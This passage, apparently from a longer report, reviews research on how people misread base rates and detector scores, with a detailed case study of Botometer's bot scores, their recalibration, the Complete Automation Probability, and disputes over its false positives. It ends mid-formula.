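People with less mathematical training tend to go wrong earlier. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) reports seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population. In the first experiment's problem, 100 of 10,000 people have a form of diabetes, and a genetic test is positive for 95 of these 100 and for 4,950 of the other 9,900. When people read these counts in wording taken from earlier research, 2 of 198 gave the correct answer, 95 out of 5,045. With probabilities, 7 of 205 answered correctly, so natural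 frequencies gave no advantage in this wording.

Sirota and colleagues counted only exact answers as correct, but they found that this had not excluded people who reasoned well and made an arithmetic mistake. Of the 84 answers between 1% and 2% in the group given counts, 70 were just the base rate, such as 100 out of 10,000, so these people had ignored the test result.

In the same experiment, better wording raised the share of correct answers with natural frequencies to 11%, well above the 3% with probabilities. Sirota and colleagues named both groups in full where the usual text has "12 of every 15 such women". They introduced the false alarms with "In addition to those 12 women", a hint to add the two numbers, and reworded the question to name the groups in the same order as the blanks in the answer. Across the experiments, between 1% and 4% of answers were correct with the usual wording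 of natural frequencies, and between about 10% and 28% with the improved wording. In the fifth experiment, rewording only the question gave 6% correct answers, rewording only the facts gave 11%, and rewording both gave 21%.

The participants in that experiment also got the arithmetic without the story, and 87% solved it. So most of them could add and divide but did not know which numbers to use. In the sixth experiment, counts that no longer reflected the base rate produced 4% correct answers even with the improved wording, while natural frequencies produced 23%. An explanation of why false alarms occur, which had helped a lot in the experiment with the harmless cyst, made little difference here (3.5% correct, against 1.9% without it).

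Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, gave 234 Israeli students a mammography problem in counts. Every version gave four facts, but the solution took between one and four steps, depending on which facts it gave. Among students who had to answer with a count, 55% were right when the solution took one step, 21% when it took two, and 10% when it took four. The extra steps were only additions and subtractions of whole numbers.

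The question's format mattered too. When only one step was left, 32% answered correctly if the question asked for the probability that one woman had cancer, compared with 55% otherwise. A second experiment used a scenario more like AI-text or bot detection, in which an insurance company uses a device to identify dishonest claimants. The 166 students had to judge how many of the people flagged by the device were really dishonest.

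| Facts | Question asks for a count | Question asks for a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 37% correct | 20% correct |
| Percentages | 10% correct | 33% correct |

When the question used the same format as the facts, people given percentages did nearly as well as people given counts. This problem took only one step in either format, so counts saved little arithmetic. The results for mismatched formats suggest that readers may go wrong if someone gives them a detector's error rates as counts and they then ask, as they naturally will, "What is the chance that this essay is AI-written?"

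### Readers who are good with numbers

Numeracy is the ability to work with basic numbers and probabilities. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, measured it in 346 American college students with an 11-question test and divided them near the middle into higher and lower scorers. Each student solved a problem about prenatal screening and another about drunk driving, one stated in counts and the other in probabilities.

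| Group | Screening, probabilities | Screening, counts | Driving, probabilities | Driving, counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher numeracy | 1% | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| Lower numeracy | 0% | 7% | 1% | 10% |

Chapman and Liu concluded that natural frequencies mainly help people who are already good with numbers. This is clearly true in percentage points but not in relative terms, at least for the driving problem, where the share of correct answers rose about tenfold in the less numerate group and a little more than fourfold in the more numerate one. Because so few students answered correctly in the probability format, the relative gains depend on one or two students, so percentage points are more useful for estimating how many readers will understand a report. Even with natural frequencies, at least 90% of the less numerate students answered incorrectly.

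A common mistake was to find the right numerator but divide it by the total. In the driving problem, 55 drunk drivers had an accident and 500 did not, but many students answered 55 out of 10,000 instead of 55 out of 555. With Schnell's detector, the same mistake would be to answer 95 out of 10,000.

Researchers disagree about how well the result has replicated. Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau call it robust and cite two later studies. McDowell and Jacobs call the evidence mixed, because more numerate people do better in both formats and it is unclear whether natural frequencies increase their advantage. They cite a 2009 study by Galesic, Gigerenzer and Straubinger in which natural frequencies helped elderly people, and other studies in which children benefited.

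Profession seems to matter in a similar way. In 2006, Bramwell, West and Salmon gave a prenatal screening problem to obstetricians, midwives, pregnant women and the women's companions. Natural frequencies helped only the obstetricians, and none of the midwives given natural frequencies answered correctly. Chapman and Liu suspect that the obstetricians were more numerate, but the obstetricians may also have known more about screening, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

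### Pictures, cards and training

A 2026 paper, *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, still ranks natural frequencies among the most thoroughly tested aids to this kind of reasoning. Researchers have also tried to increase their effect with pictures. Two popular kinds are tree diagrams, which split a group at each branch, and icon arrays, which show each person as a symbol in a grid.

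The average gain is 22 or 23 points, but it differs greatly between pictures. In a 1996 experiment by Cosmides and Tooby, 76% of participants solved the Harvard problem when they saw the people as a grid of 100 squares, and 92% did when they filled in the squares themselves. These shares may be too high, because dividing the one sick person by the 50 false alarms also gives the correct answer of 2%. Sloman and colleagues found no benefit from adding overlapping circles to a problem in natural frequencies. In 2011, Moro, Bodanza and Freidin tried diagrams that showed the sets without drawing them to scale. Most participants could read the sets off the diagrams, but the diagrams didn't help them solve more problems. This result counts against the view that people only need to see how the sets nest.

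Trees and tables work better with counts than with probabilities. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, a 2023 review, reports 42% correct answers when texts, trees and tables used natural frequencies, significantly more than when they used probabilities. Many people still make mistakes with counts. All the students in Regensburg drew or saw a tree, but only 36% solved the problems that gave counts. Grids may be better for people who are weak with numbers. Navarrete and Mandel describe a study of medical patients by Garcia-Retamero and colleagues in which grids helped the less numerate patients more.

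Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau, in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (2015), let some participants handle cards representing the cases in a problem. In one problem, 12 of 20 pupils watch too much television, and 6 of these 12 wear glasses, as do 2 of the other 8. Participants had to work out how many of the pupils with glasses watch too much television. Some had only pen and paper. Others also received 20 cards, one for each pupil, with a television or a bicycle on one side and a child with or without glasses on the other. They could pick out the 8 children with glasses, turn those cards over and count 6 televisions.

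In the first experiment, 90 people worked on three problems stated in natural frequencies. They got 52% right with pen and paper and 73% with cards. In the second, another 90 people were given the problems in probabilities, and the cards raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 57%. Spelling out the missing figures in the text did not help when Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues tried it in a third experiment. Nobody solved the probability version, and the share for natural frequencies fell from 41% to 28%, though this drop could be due to chance.

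The pack of cards in the second experiment is itself a natural frequency, so the result is weaker evidence for probabilities than it looks. Anyone who sorted the cards could ignore the percentages in the text. The cards also matched the problems exactly, and in a pilot test people stopped using them when they didn't match. A pack would be harder to use for detectors because AI-written essays may be rare. If the base rate is 1%, a pack needs at least 100 cards to include one AI-written essay.

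Training has produced the highest scores. In 2001, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer taught people to turn probabilities into trees of counts, in courses lasting between 1 hour 45 minutes and 3 hours. The median participant then solved every problem, and still did so five weeks later. The gains from learning probability trees faded. Participants who learned Bayes' rule kept up their performance at a later test only if they were paid for it, while those who learned natural frequencies did so with or without pay.

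Shorter courses help less. After a less intensive tutorial by Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage, about half of the answers were correct. Other researchers found that training in one type of probability problem did not carry over to another type. Mandel gave intelligence analysts brief instruction with trees of counts, and their estimates then contradicted one another less. A university could require its instructors to take a two-hour course before it gives them access to a detector, but a company that sells detector results to the public can't expect that of its customers.

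### Counts to work from, or the answer as a count

Almost all of these experiments gave people counts and asked them to work out the predictive value. A report's writer could instead work out the predictive value and state it as a count. For Schnell's detector at a base rate of 1%, the writer could list the 100 AI-written essays, the 95 right flags and the 495 wrong ones, and leave the calculation to the reader. Or the writer could state that 95 of every 590 flagged essays are AI-written, which is about 16 in 100, so that readers only have to understand the figure.

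Chapman and Liu also distinguish understanding a number from calculating with it, and illustrate the difference with research on medical communication. In 2007, Peters and colleagues asked adults to compare hospitals by how many nurses they had for their patients. Some saw the number of patients per nurse, where a lower figure is better, and others saw the number of nurses per 100 patients, where a higher figure is better. The less numerate adults understood the second format better and chose more accurately with it, while the format made little difference to the more numerate ones. In Chapman and Liu's own experiment, which required a calculation, the more numerate students gained most from counts. So giving readers an already calculated figure in a good format may help the less numerate ones, who benefit less from counts alone.

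That is an inference, since none of these experiments compared readers given the separate counts with readers given the finished predictive value. Ayal and Beyth-Marom's one-step problem comes closest. Students read that 92 of 100 women with a positive test did not have cancer, and had to say how many of another 100 such women did. The text gave them the false discovery proportion, but 45% still failed to answer 8. Three other facts in the problem may have distracted them. Scores were much lower on problems with more steps, which suggests that doing the calculation for readers helps a great deal, but they can still miss the answer among figures they don't need.

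Stating a risk as a count can also change how large it seems. In a 2006 study by Peters and colleagues, less numerate people rated a risk of 10 out of 100 as larger than a risk of 10%, while more numerate people rated the two about the same. Some instructors might therefore find "16 of every 100 flagged essays are AI-written" more incriminating than "16% of flagged essays are AI-written".

The finished figure is accurate only if the assumed base rate is. At a base rate of 5% instead of 1%, half of the same detector's flags are right, and an instructor who has been told "95 of every 590" can't see how to correct the figure. Separate counts show where the base rate enters, although few participants in these experiments could have redone the calculation. Group size also matters. When Ayal and Beyth-Marom asked about a sample of a different size from the one in the facts, participants did better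 answering with a probability than with a count, even when the facts were in counts. An instructor with 12 flagged essays would have to scale 95 of 590 down to about 2 of 12, so 16% is easier to use.

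## How Botometer changed its bot score after users misread it

In 2018, Botometer's makers added a figure for the chance that an account was a bot, because many users had mistaken the original score for a probability. The tool calculated this figure from the account's score and an assumed base rate, whereas the medical experiments mostly left the calculation to the participants.

### What the raw score measured

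Researchers at Indiana University released Botometer in May 2014 as BotOrNot. When a visitor entered the name of a Twitter account, the program collected the account's recent tweets and turned them into more than 1,000 numerical features, such as the time between tweets. It then returned what *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) called a "bot-likelihood score". The paper's picture of the results screen shows "User 81%", "Content 54%" and "Network 40%", each from a separate classifier using only one group of features. Most visitors would take such a percentage for a probability.

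The classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree runs a series of tests on an account's features, then votes "bot" or "human". The raw score is the share of trees that vote "bot". Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, used 100 trees, so a score of 0.30 meant that 30 trees had voted "bot". The score doesn't measure how many accounts with 30 such votes are bots. If only 5 in 100 of them were, their score would still be 0.30.

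Yang, Varol and colleagues (2019), in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, describe two ways users misread a score of 0.30. Some thought it meant that 30% of accounts with similar features were bots, and others thought it meant that the account itself was 30% automated. Based on early feedback, Yang and colleagues call these misreadings "prevalent", but they don't say how many users made either one. The confusion persisted even though the website explained the score.

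The makers' own descriptions probably added to the confusion. Varol and colleagues wrote that the score represented "the likelihood that the user is a bot". In statistics, a likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, but in ordinary English the word means probability. Users also had some reason to read a score as "30% automated", because the makers count an account as a bot if software controls it completely or in part. In a later tutorial, *Botometer 101*, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) explain that a score close to one means the account is "highly automated", but warn that an account with a score of 0.7 is not "70% bot".

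A hand check by Varol and colleagues suggests roughly how far the raw scores were from probabilities. They drew 300 accounts at random from each tenth of the scale and labelled them with the help of four volunteers. For scores above 0.8, the classifier's accuracy was "above 70%". If the scores had been probabilities, between 80% and 100% of these accounts would have been bots, so the true share was probably somewhat lower than the scores implied. The labels are uncertain, though, because annotators who looked at the same account agreed only 75% of the time.

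### Recalibration and a scale from 0 to 5

The third version of Botometer, released in May 2018, had new features and more training data. The makers also changed how it presented scores by recalibrating the score, moving it to a scale from 0 to 5, and adding a separate probability.

Recalibration dealt with a problem that a visitor who checked only one account could not notice. Most raw scores fell near the middle of the range, so the classifier seemed unsure about most accounts. Yang and colleagues corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of accounts with known labels:

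$$F(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs)}}$$

Here s is the raw score, F(s) is the calibrated score, and a and b are chosen to make the calibrated scores fit the labels as well as possible. To check the result, Yang and colleagues sorted the training accounts into 20 bins by score and compared each bin's average score with its share of bots. The two should match if the scores are well calibrated.

The curve always rises, so recalibration doesn't change how accounts rank by score. It therefore doesn't make the detector any better at telling bots from humans.

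The match between scores and shares of bots also holds only for a population like the training data, which Yang and colleagues describe as roughly half bots and half humans. Their list of training data has 57,155 bots and 30,853 humans, so 65% of the accounts are bots. They may have calibrated the score on a balanced selection, as Varol and colleagues did when testing an earlier version, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

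Botometer's new scale multiplied the calibrated score by five, so 0.80 became 4.0. The change was meant to stop visitors from reading the score as a probability. But visitors can easily convert 4.0 out of 5 back to 80%, and Yang and colleagues report no test of whether they did.

### The Complete Automation Probability

Visitors came to Botometer's website to find out whether an account was a bot, but they could not work this out from even a calibrated score without a base rate. The developers therefore added the Complete Automation Probability (CAP), which applies Bayes' theorem to the account's score rather than to a yes-or-no flag.

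The calculation requires an estimate of how often bots and humans get each score. The training accounts provide that estimate, but the raw scores increase in steps, and sorting them into bins produced sudden jumps. Yang and colleagues tried several ways of smoothing the two distributions and settled on 40th-degree polynomials.

Varol and colleagues had estimated that 9% to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. Botometer used the top of that range, 15%, as the base rate for every account, whether or not that rate suited the accounts that people checked.

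Suppose an account has a calibrated score of 0.80, and the calibration data were half bots and half humans. The odds that the account is a bot were 1 to 1 before the score and 4 to 1 after it, so the likelihood ratio is 4. At a base rate of 15%, the odds start at 15 to 85, and multiplying by 4 gives 60 to 85. The chance that the account is a bot is then 60 / 145, or about 41%.

The same calculation works with 1,000 accounts, 150 of them bots and 850 human. Suppose 40% of the bots and 10% of the humans score about 0.80, which keeps the likelihood ratio at 4.

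| | Bots | Humans | All accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of about 0.80 | 60 | 85 | 145 |
| Any other score | 90 | 765 | 855 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 145 accounts with this score, 60 are bots, so an account that the website rates 4.0 out of 5 is still more likely to be human than automated. The next table shows the same calculation for other scores.

| Score on the website | Calibrated score | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a bot at a 15% base rate |
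|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 1 | 15% |
| 4.0 | 0.80 | 4 | 41% |
| 4.5 | 0.90 | 9 | 61% |
| 4.9 | 0.98 | 49 | 90% |

On Botometer's scale from 0 to 5, an account with a score of about 4.25 is as likely to be a bot as a human. Most people would probably expect even odds at 2.5.

These conversions depend on the balance of bots and humans in the calibration data. If the makers calibrated on all the accounts in their list, 65% of which were bots, a score of 0.80 has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2, and the chance that the account is a bot falls from 41% to 28%. This problem affects anyone who tries to work out a probability from the displayed score, but it doesn't affect the CAP, which Botometer calculates from separate curves for bots and humans.

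A probability also gives users a reason to choose one cut-off over another. According to Yang and colleagues, some Twitter bots used Botometer to expose other bots, and their operators had to pick a fairly arbitrary score at which to accuse an account. Researchers have the same difficulty. The tutorial compares tweets about two cryptocurrencies with tweets about Apple's shares. With a cut-off of 0.5 on the raw score, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets than of the Apple tweets, but a cut-off of 0.7 reversed the result. Published studies have used both cut-offs, and 0.5 is the most common, perhaps because it looks like "more likely than not".

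*Investigating Italian disinformation spreading on Twitter* used a 50% cut-off on the CAP instead. It found only two bot-like accounts in the core of a disinformation network, with CAPs of 58% and 64%. A manual check confirmed that one automatically shared random news and that the other was a disinformation site's official spam account. With a balanced calibration, a CAP of 50% corresponds to a calibrated score of 0.85, so this cut-off is much stricter than a calibrated score of 0.5 and would classify an account scoring 0.80 as human.

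The name "Complete Automation Probability" can also mislead. The score is the probability that an account belongs with the accounts labelled as bots, and its makers' definition of a bot includes partly automated accounts. A person who posts by hand during the day and lets a program post at night might fit that definition. The Italian study explains the score as the probability that an account is "completely automated", which is the natural reading of the name.

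Visitors may not have heard about these changes. The Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) at Indiana University announced the upgrade in *Three new tools to study and counter online disinformation* (2018), which describes Botometer's score as "based on the likelihood that the account is automated" and doesn't mention the new scale or the CAP.

### What 731 visitors thought of the scores

Between August and October 2018, Yang and colleagues surveyed visitors to the Botometer website and got usable answers from 731. More than a third used the tool at least once a week. Over 80% believed it classified accounts accurately, and over 80% found its scores easy to understand. People who had used Botometer both before and after May 2018 could compare the versions, and Yang and colleagues conclude that users seemed to appreciate the changes.

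Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these respondents were self-selected and tended to be active users. People who had found the scores baffling and stopped visiting the site could not take part. Respondents could also skip the question about understanding.

The survey's main problem is that it asked whether people felt they understood the scores but never tested whether they did, and a more representative sample would not have fixed that. Someone who misreads 4.0 out of 5 as an 80% chance that an account is a bot would also find the score easy to understand. To test understanding, the survey could have asked how many of 100 accounts with a score of 4.0 were likely to be bots.

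The comparison of versions also can't show which change people liked, because the new version introduced a new scale, a new probability, new features and new training data all at once. A visitor might have preferred it just because its results seemed more accurate.

Overall, survey respondents were about equally worried about humans being misclassified as bots and bots being misclassified as humans. Occasional users worried more about the misclassified humans, and frequent users more about the missed bots. Yang and colleagues give the examples of an occasional user who checks whether their own account looks like a bot and an advertiser who wants to know how many of a celebrity's followers are fake. The occasional user needs a probability for one account, while the advertiser needs to know how many mistakes a cut-off produces across thousands of accounts.

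### The tutorial's 10%

By 2022, the website accompanied the probability with a statement about groups of accounts. In the tutorial's example, an account has a raw score of 0.96, displayed as 4.8 out of 5, and a CAP of 90%. According to the tutorial, the website gives the share of humans instead of bots, stating that 10% of the accounts that score above 4.8 are "labeled as humans".

This comes close to a natural frequency. It gives the share of all accounts scoring above 4.8 that are human, so the reader doesn't have to calculate it. But it leaves out the base rate, so a reader who thinks bots are rarer among the accounts they are checking can't adjust the 10%. The figure combines scores from labelled training accounts with an assumption about how common bots are on Twitter, but the word "labeled" makes it sound as if somebody had inspected a sample of Twitter accounts with such scores.

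The tutorial then wrongly describes the 10% as "a false positive rate of 10%". It is the false discovery proportion, because it is a share of the accounts above the cut-off, not of all human accounts.

The share of accounts above the cut-off that are human can be ten times the false-positive rate. Suppose again that there are 1,000 accounts, 150 bots and 850 humans, and that half of the bots, 75, score above 4.8. If 90% of the accounts above the cut-off are bots, about 8 humans are above it too. Those 8 are 10% of the 83 accounts above the cut-off, but only 1% of the 850 humans. Even if all 150 bots scored above 4.8 and the share of bots stayed at 90%, about 17 humans would be above the cut-off, a false-positive rate of 2%.

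A researcher who believed the tutorial's label would assume a false-positive rate of 10% and expect 85 of the 850 humans to score above the cut-off, along with the 75 bots. Only 47% of those 160 accounts would be bots, instead of 90%, so the researcher could reject a cut-off that is in fact quite strict.

The mistake appears in both the tutorial's January 2022 preprint and the journal version from that August. One of the tutorial's three authors was also the lead author of the 2019 paper, which explains the role of the base rate correctly. If people who know the subject this well can confuse the two rates, a detector's website should not rely on the terms alone. A statement such as "Of every 83 accounts above this score, 8 are human" makes the error less likely.

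The tutorial's probability also differs slightly from the one Yang and colleagues defined in 2019. It is the chance that an account with a given score or higher is a bot, while theirs covered only accounts with exactly that score. CNetS, the research centre behind Botometer, made the change deliberately, announcing in *Botometer V4* (2020) that the CAP was "now a cumulative probability".

The cumulative figure is usually higher because it includes accounts that look even more like bots. In the example with 1,000 accounts, 60 bots and 85 humans scored about 4.0, so an account with that score had a 41% chance of being a bot. Suppose another 60 bots and 15 humans scored higher. Then 120 of the 220 accounts at 4.0 or above are bots, and the chance is 55%. The same account would be probably human under the 2019 definition and probably a bot under the 2020 one, even though its score and the base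 rate were the same.

The cumulative probability suits an advertiser who counts every follower above a cut-off as fake, but it is misleading for someone checking a single account. If 10% of all accounts scoring 4.8 or higher are human, the human share among those that only just reach 4.8 is normally higher, so accusing one of them on the basis of a 90% bot probability would be overconfident.

### Scores without the redesign

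The makers switched the website to a scale from 0 to 5, but many researchers got their scores through Botometer's programming interface, which let their own software check accounts in bulk. The interface continued to supply raw scores between 0 and 1, so the new scale could not correct misreadings of those scores. The 2022 article *Measuring user engagement with low credibility media sources* still describes such a score as one that "represents the probability that an account is automated". Its authors were otherwise careful, and had three people check 150 accounts by hand.

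Since June 2024, Botometer has mainly been an archive called Botometer X. It no longer fetches data from Twitter and supplies scores calculated from data collected before June 2023. The sample output in OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API* gives each account a single score between 0 and 1, such as 0.21, and the date it was calculated, but no CAP. Indiana University's catalogue entry, *Botometer Pro Api*, states that users can also have new scores calculated if they provide the data themselves. The entry's only explanation of the scores is that higher ones indicate "more bot-like behavior".

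A user who sees a score of 0.21 could easily read it as a 21% chance that the account is a bot, just as users of the early versions read 0.30 as a 30% chance. The 2018 curves can't convert the score into a probability, because the archived scores come from BotometerLite, a different model that uses only an account's profile information.

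## Which accounts were checked, and whether Botometer's base rate fitted them

Botometer's 15% base rate was an estimate for all active Twitter accounts, but visitors didn't pick accounts at random. Some looked up accounts they suspected, and others looked up their own. If bots were rarer or more common among these accounts than on Twitter as a whole, the probability Botometer gave was wrong, even though its makers had applied Bayes' theorem correctly.

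Suppose, as before, that 40% of bots and 10% of humans score about 4.0 out of 5. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 accounts at three base rates.

| Base rate | Bots with this score | Humans with this score | Chance that the account is a bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 17% |
| 15% | 60 of 150 | 85 of 850 | 41% |
| 50% | 200 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 80% |

A base rate of 50% might suit a batch of accounts that all posted the same cryptocurrency advertisement, but even 5% is probably too high when people check their own accounts.

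### The same detector with fewer bots

For *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) collected Botometer scores every day for three months in 2019. They combined five datasets totalling 4,134 accounts: 516 German politicians, 502 US politicians, 928 mostly self-declared bots, 27 German-language bots, and 2,161 accounts that Botometer's makers had labelled. Bots made up 40% of the accounts.

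Researchers usually judge a bot detector by the area under its ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every cut-off. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen human, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Botometer's area was 0.85 on the combined data.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also used the precision-recall curve, which plots precision (the positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity). On the combined data, the area under this curve was 0.77. They then drew 100,000 accounts from the same data so that 15% were bots, and the area fell to 0.50. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.85.

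Their results for a single cut-off help explain the difference. At a raw score of 0.76 and a base rate of 15%, Botometer caught 20% of the bots, and 59% of the accounts it flagged were bots. Among 1,000 accounts, that means it flagged 30 of the 150 bots and about 21 of the 850 humans. At the original base rate of 40%, the same error rates would flag 80 of 400 bots and about 15 of 600 humans, so 84% of the flagged accounts would be bots. The ROC curve would stay the same because it plots the share of bots flagged against the share of humans flagged, and neither share depends on the base rate.

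The fall in the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.77 to 0.50 looks worse than it is, because the score for random guessing equals the base rate, which also fell, from 0.40 to 0.15. Resampling can also raise the area. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined the German politicians with only the 27 German bots, 5% of the accounts were bots. Resampling to 15% bots raised the area from 0.10 to 0.27.

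Rauchfleisch and Kaiser took the 15% base rate from Botometer's makers and called the exercise a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how common bots were. It does show that the likelihood ratio of a flag, like the base rate, can differ between populations. In the set of German politicians and the 928 bots, again resampled to 15% bots, only 24% of the accounts above 0.76 were bots, compared with 59% in the combined data. The likelihood ratio was therefore less than 2 in the German set and about 8 in the combined data. A user who knew the right base rate for German politicians would still get a wrong probability from error rates measured on other accounts.

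Most of these accounts should have been easy to classify. Botometer's makers suggested that some of the German politicians might use automation, so Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who scored above 0.76. They found one whose Facebook posts also went out on Twitter. Most of the others had been inactive.

Published studies have also used very different cut-offs. Pew Research Center used 0.43 after comparing scores with 100 accounts that people had classified by hand, while Keller and Klinger used 0.76 in a study of German political parties' followers. Zhang and colleagues used a Complete Automation Probability of 25%, and in the 15% simulation, 55% of the accounts flagged at that cut-off were bots. The result could also depend on the day of the check, since 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians had scores on both sides of 0.76 during the three months.

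### What counts as a bot

In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), Gallwitz and Kreil repeated an analysis by Keller and Klinger, who had reported that 9.9% of the German parties' followers were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil used the same cut-off in May 2019, Botometer flagged 51.8% of 521,991 followers. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th and inspected the resulting 109 by hand, judging that none was a bot. More than a fifth of these had only ever posted one tweet. When Gallwitz and Kreil created new accounts and posted a single tweet, Botometer gave those accounts nearly the highest possible score.

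Gallwitz and Kreil also selected 132 accounts to inspect from a list of 197,971 supposed bots, which Dunn and colleagues had shared from their study of vaccine tweets. Of the 132, 11 no longer existed, and 116 belonged to humans or organisations and showed no sign of automation. Many of their owners were doctors or scientists using their real names. The remaining five used automation harmlessly, for example to post job openings at Dutch research institutions.

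Gallwitz and Kreil define a social bot as an automated account that pretends to be human and that a malicious actor uses to manipulate public opinion. None of the 121 surviving accounts met that definition, while five met the one used by Botometer's makers, which includes partly automated accounts. The share of correct flags was 0% or 4%, depending on the definition.

Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that the best guess for the number of social bots among the German followers was zero. But if 2.7% of the flagged accounts (more than 7,000) had been social bots, a random sample of 109 would still have contained none about one time in twenty. Gallwitz and Kreil also didn't inspect any accounts that Botometer had rated human.

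A random sample of accounts has more bearing on the base rate than a list of flagged accounts. In one study, researchers inspected a random sample of 500 users who had tweeted about wearing masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. If 15% had been bots, the researchers should have found about 75, but they found none. Botometer flagged 29 of the 500, many of whom were just unusually active.

Cresci and colleagues, including Botometer's Yang and Menczer, replied in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023). They objected that Gallwitz and Kreil had judged the tool on a small, selective set of public figures, whose accounts are often run by social media teams. They also accused the pair of changing the criteria for a bot within the study. Gallwitz and Kreil had counted accounts that automatically post news headlines or copy posts from other apps as human. They had ignored suspended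 accounts in one analysis and treated them as human in another. Cresci and colleagues considered it unfair to test a detector with a different definition from the one its makers used.

The objection about public figures applies to some of Gallwitz and Kreil's other tests, such as a 2018 test in which Botometer flagged 47% of US Congress members on Twitter. It doesn't apply to the 109 followers or the 121 vaccine accounts, which came from lists of ordinary flagged accounts.

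The objection about definitions is stronger, but it can't explain most of the errors. Among the 109 German followers, a local party branch and another user had posted on Twitter through other social networks, and six people had tweeted through a game. Even if all eight count as partly automated, 93% of the flags were wrong. If all 11 missing vaccine accounts were bots, the share of correct flags in that sample would rise from 4% to 12%.

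The base rate also depends on how "bot" is defined, as feedback from visitors to Botometer's website shows. They could label an account as a bot, a human or a "cyborg", a mixture of the two. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots*, counted 5,710 responses, of which 1,285 were "bot", 897 "cyborg" and 3,528 "human". Bots therefore made up 23% of the labelled accounts, or 38% if cyborgs are included. Gallwitz and Kreil's definition would presumably give a much lower figure, since it also requires disguise and bad intentions. None of these figures is an estimate for Twitter, because visitors chose which accounts to label, and over a quarter of the explanations for a "human" label were claims to own the account.

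### The accounts people looked up

Elmas mainly used Botometer's server logs from September 2020 to June 2023, which recorded about 251 million queries on 99 million accounts. Most came from programs working through long lists. To find the checks that people had made themselves, Elmas first removed the 2% of requesters who had ever sent more than 500 queries in a day. They had sent 97.5% of the queries. Elmas then removed requesters who had sent more than 10 queries, typically less than 10 seconds apart, which is too fast for a person to read the results.

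That left about 1.2 million checks of 834,749 accounts, counting repeated checks by the same requester only once a day. The filtering may have missed some slow programs. Stricter rules removed many more checks but hardly changed the scores.

The accounts that people checked were not typical of Twitter. Their median age was 1,418 days and their median follower count was 591, compared with 728 days and 154 followers in a background sample of accounts that tweeted. They were 13 times as likely to be verified. They also posted more about politics and cryptocurrency, and 62% tweeted mainly in English, compared with 34% of the background accounts. A base rate estimated for active Twitter accounts in general may not fit them. Bots may be more common among accounts that somebody found suspicious, but verified accounts and people checking themselves would lower the base rate.

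The median score at the first check was 0.35, and 16.5% of the accounts scored 0.8 or higher. The 16.5% does not support Botometer's 15% base rate, because humans can score above 0.8 and bots can score below it. Of 1,000 checked accounts, 165 would score at least 0.8. They could be 40 of 50 bots and 125 of 950 humans, for a base rate of 5%, or 130 of 300 bots and 35 of 700 humans, for a base rate of 30%. Telling these cases apart would require inspecting a random sample of the checked accounts, including those with low scores.

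Elmas also looked at 801 accounts that drew collective suspicion, meaning that at least five requesters checked them on the same day. Of these, 28.3% scored 0.8 or higher. Bots may have been more common in this group, but more than two thirds of the accounts whose activity Elmas could classify were mostly retweeting, and Botometer may have mistaken some enthusiastic humans for bots, as it did in the mask study.

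Suspensions provide some evidence that doesn't come from Botometer. By August 2026, the platform had suspended 22.3% of the accounts that drew collective suspicion, compared with an estimated 12.9% of checked accounts in general. The difference remained when Elmas compared accounts with similar scores. Platforms also suspend humans for spam or abuse, and they miss some bots, so 22.3% isn't a base rate of bots either. Still, if many people are checking an account at once, it seems reasonable to start from a higher base rate than for other checked accounts, though how much higher is unknown.

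On August 5, 2022, 217 requesters checked Elon Musk's account, the most for any account in one day. At the time, Musk and Twitter were arguing in court about how many accounts were fake.

### A third of visible accounts

Musk had agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion and was trying to withdraw, claiming that the company had understated its number of false or spam accounts. Twitter had estimated in its official filings that such accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable" daily users, roughly those who could see its advertisements, according to a letter from the judge in *Twitter, Inc. v. Elon R. Musk et al* in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Musk's lawyers used Botometer to estimate that 33% of "visible accounts" were false or spam, The Independent reported. From this they derived a minimum of 10% for Twitter's accounts, according to Silicon UK's *Expert Questions Musk Twitter Bot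 Figures Amidst Legal Battle*.

Yang told the BBC that the 33% "doesn't mean anything". The lawyers hadn't said which score they used as a cut-off, and Techdirt quotes Yang explaining that lowering it from three to two labels more accounts as bots and fewer as humans. In Gallwitz and Kreil's German data, a cut-off of 0.76 classified 52% of the followers as bots, and a cut-off of 0.5 classified 67% as bots.

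Gallwitz and Kreil argue that counting flagged accounts to estimate the base rate is circular. To make as few errors as possible, a classifier should flag an account with score s only if

$$\frac{P(s \mid B)}{P(s \mid H)} > \frac{1 - P(B)}{P(B)}$$

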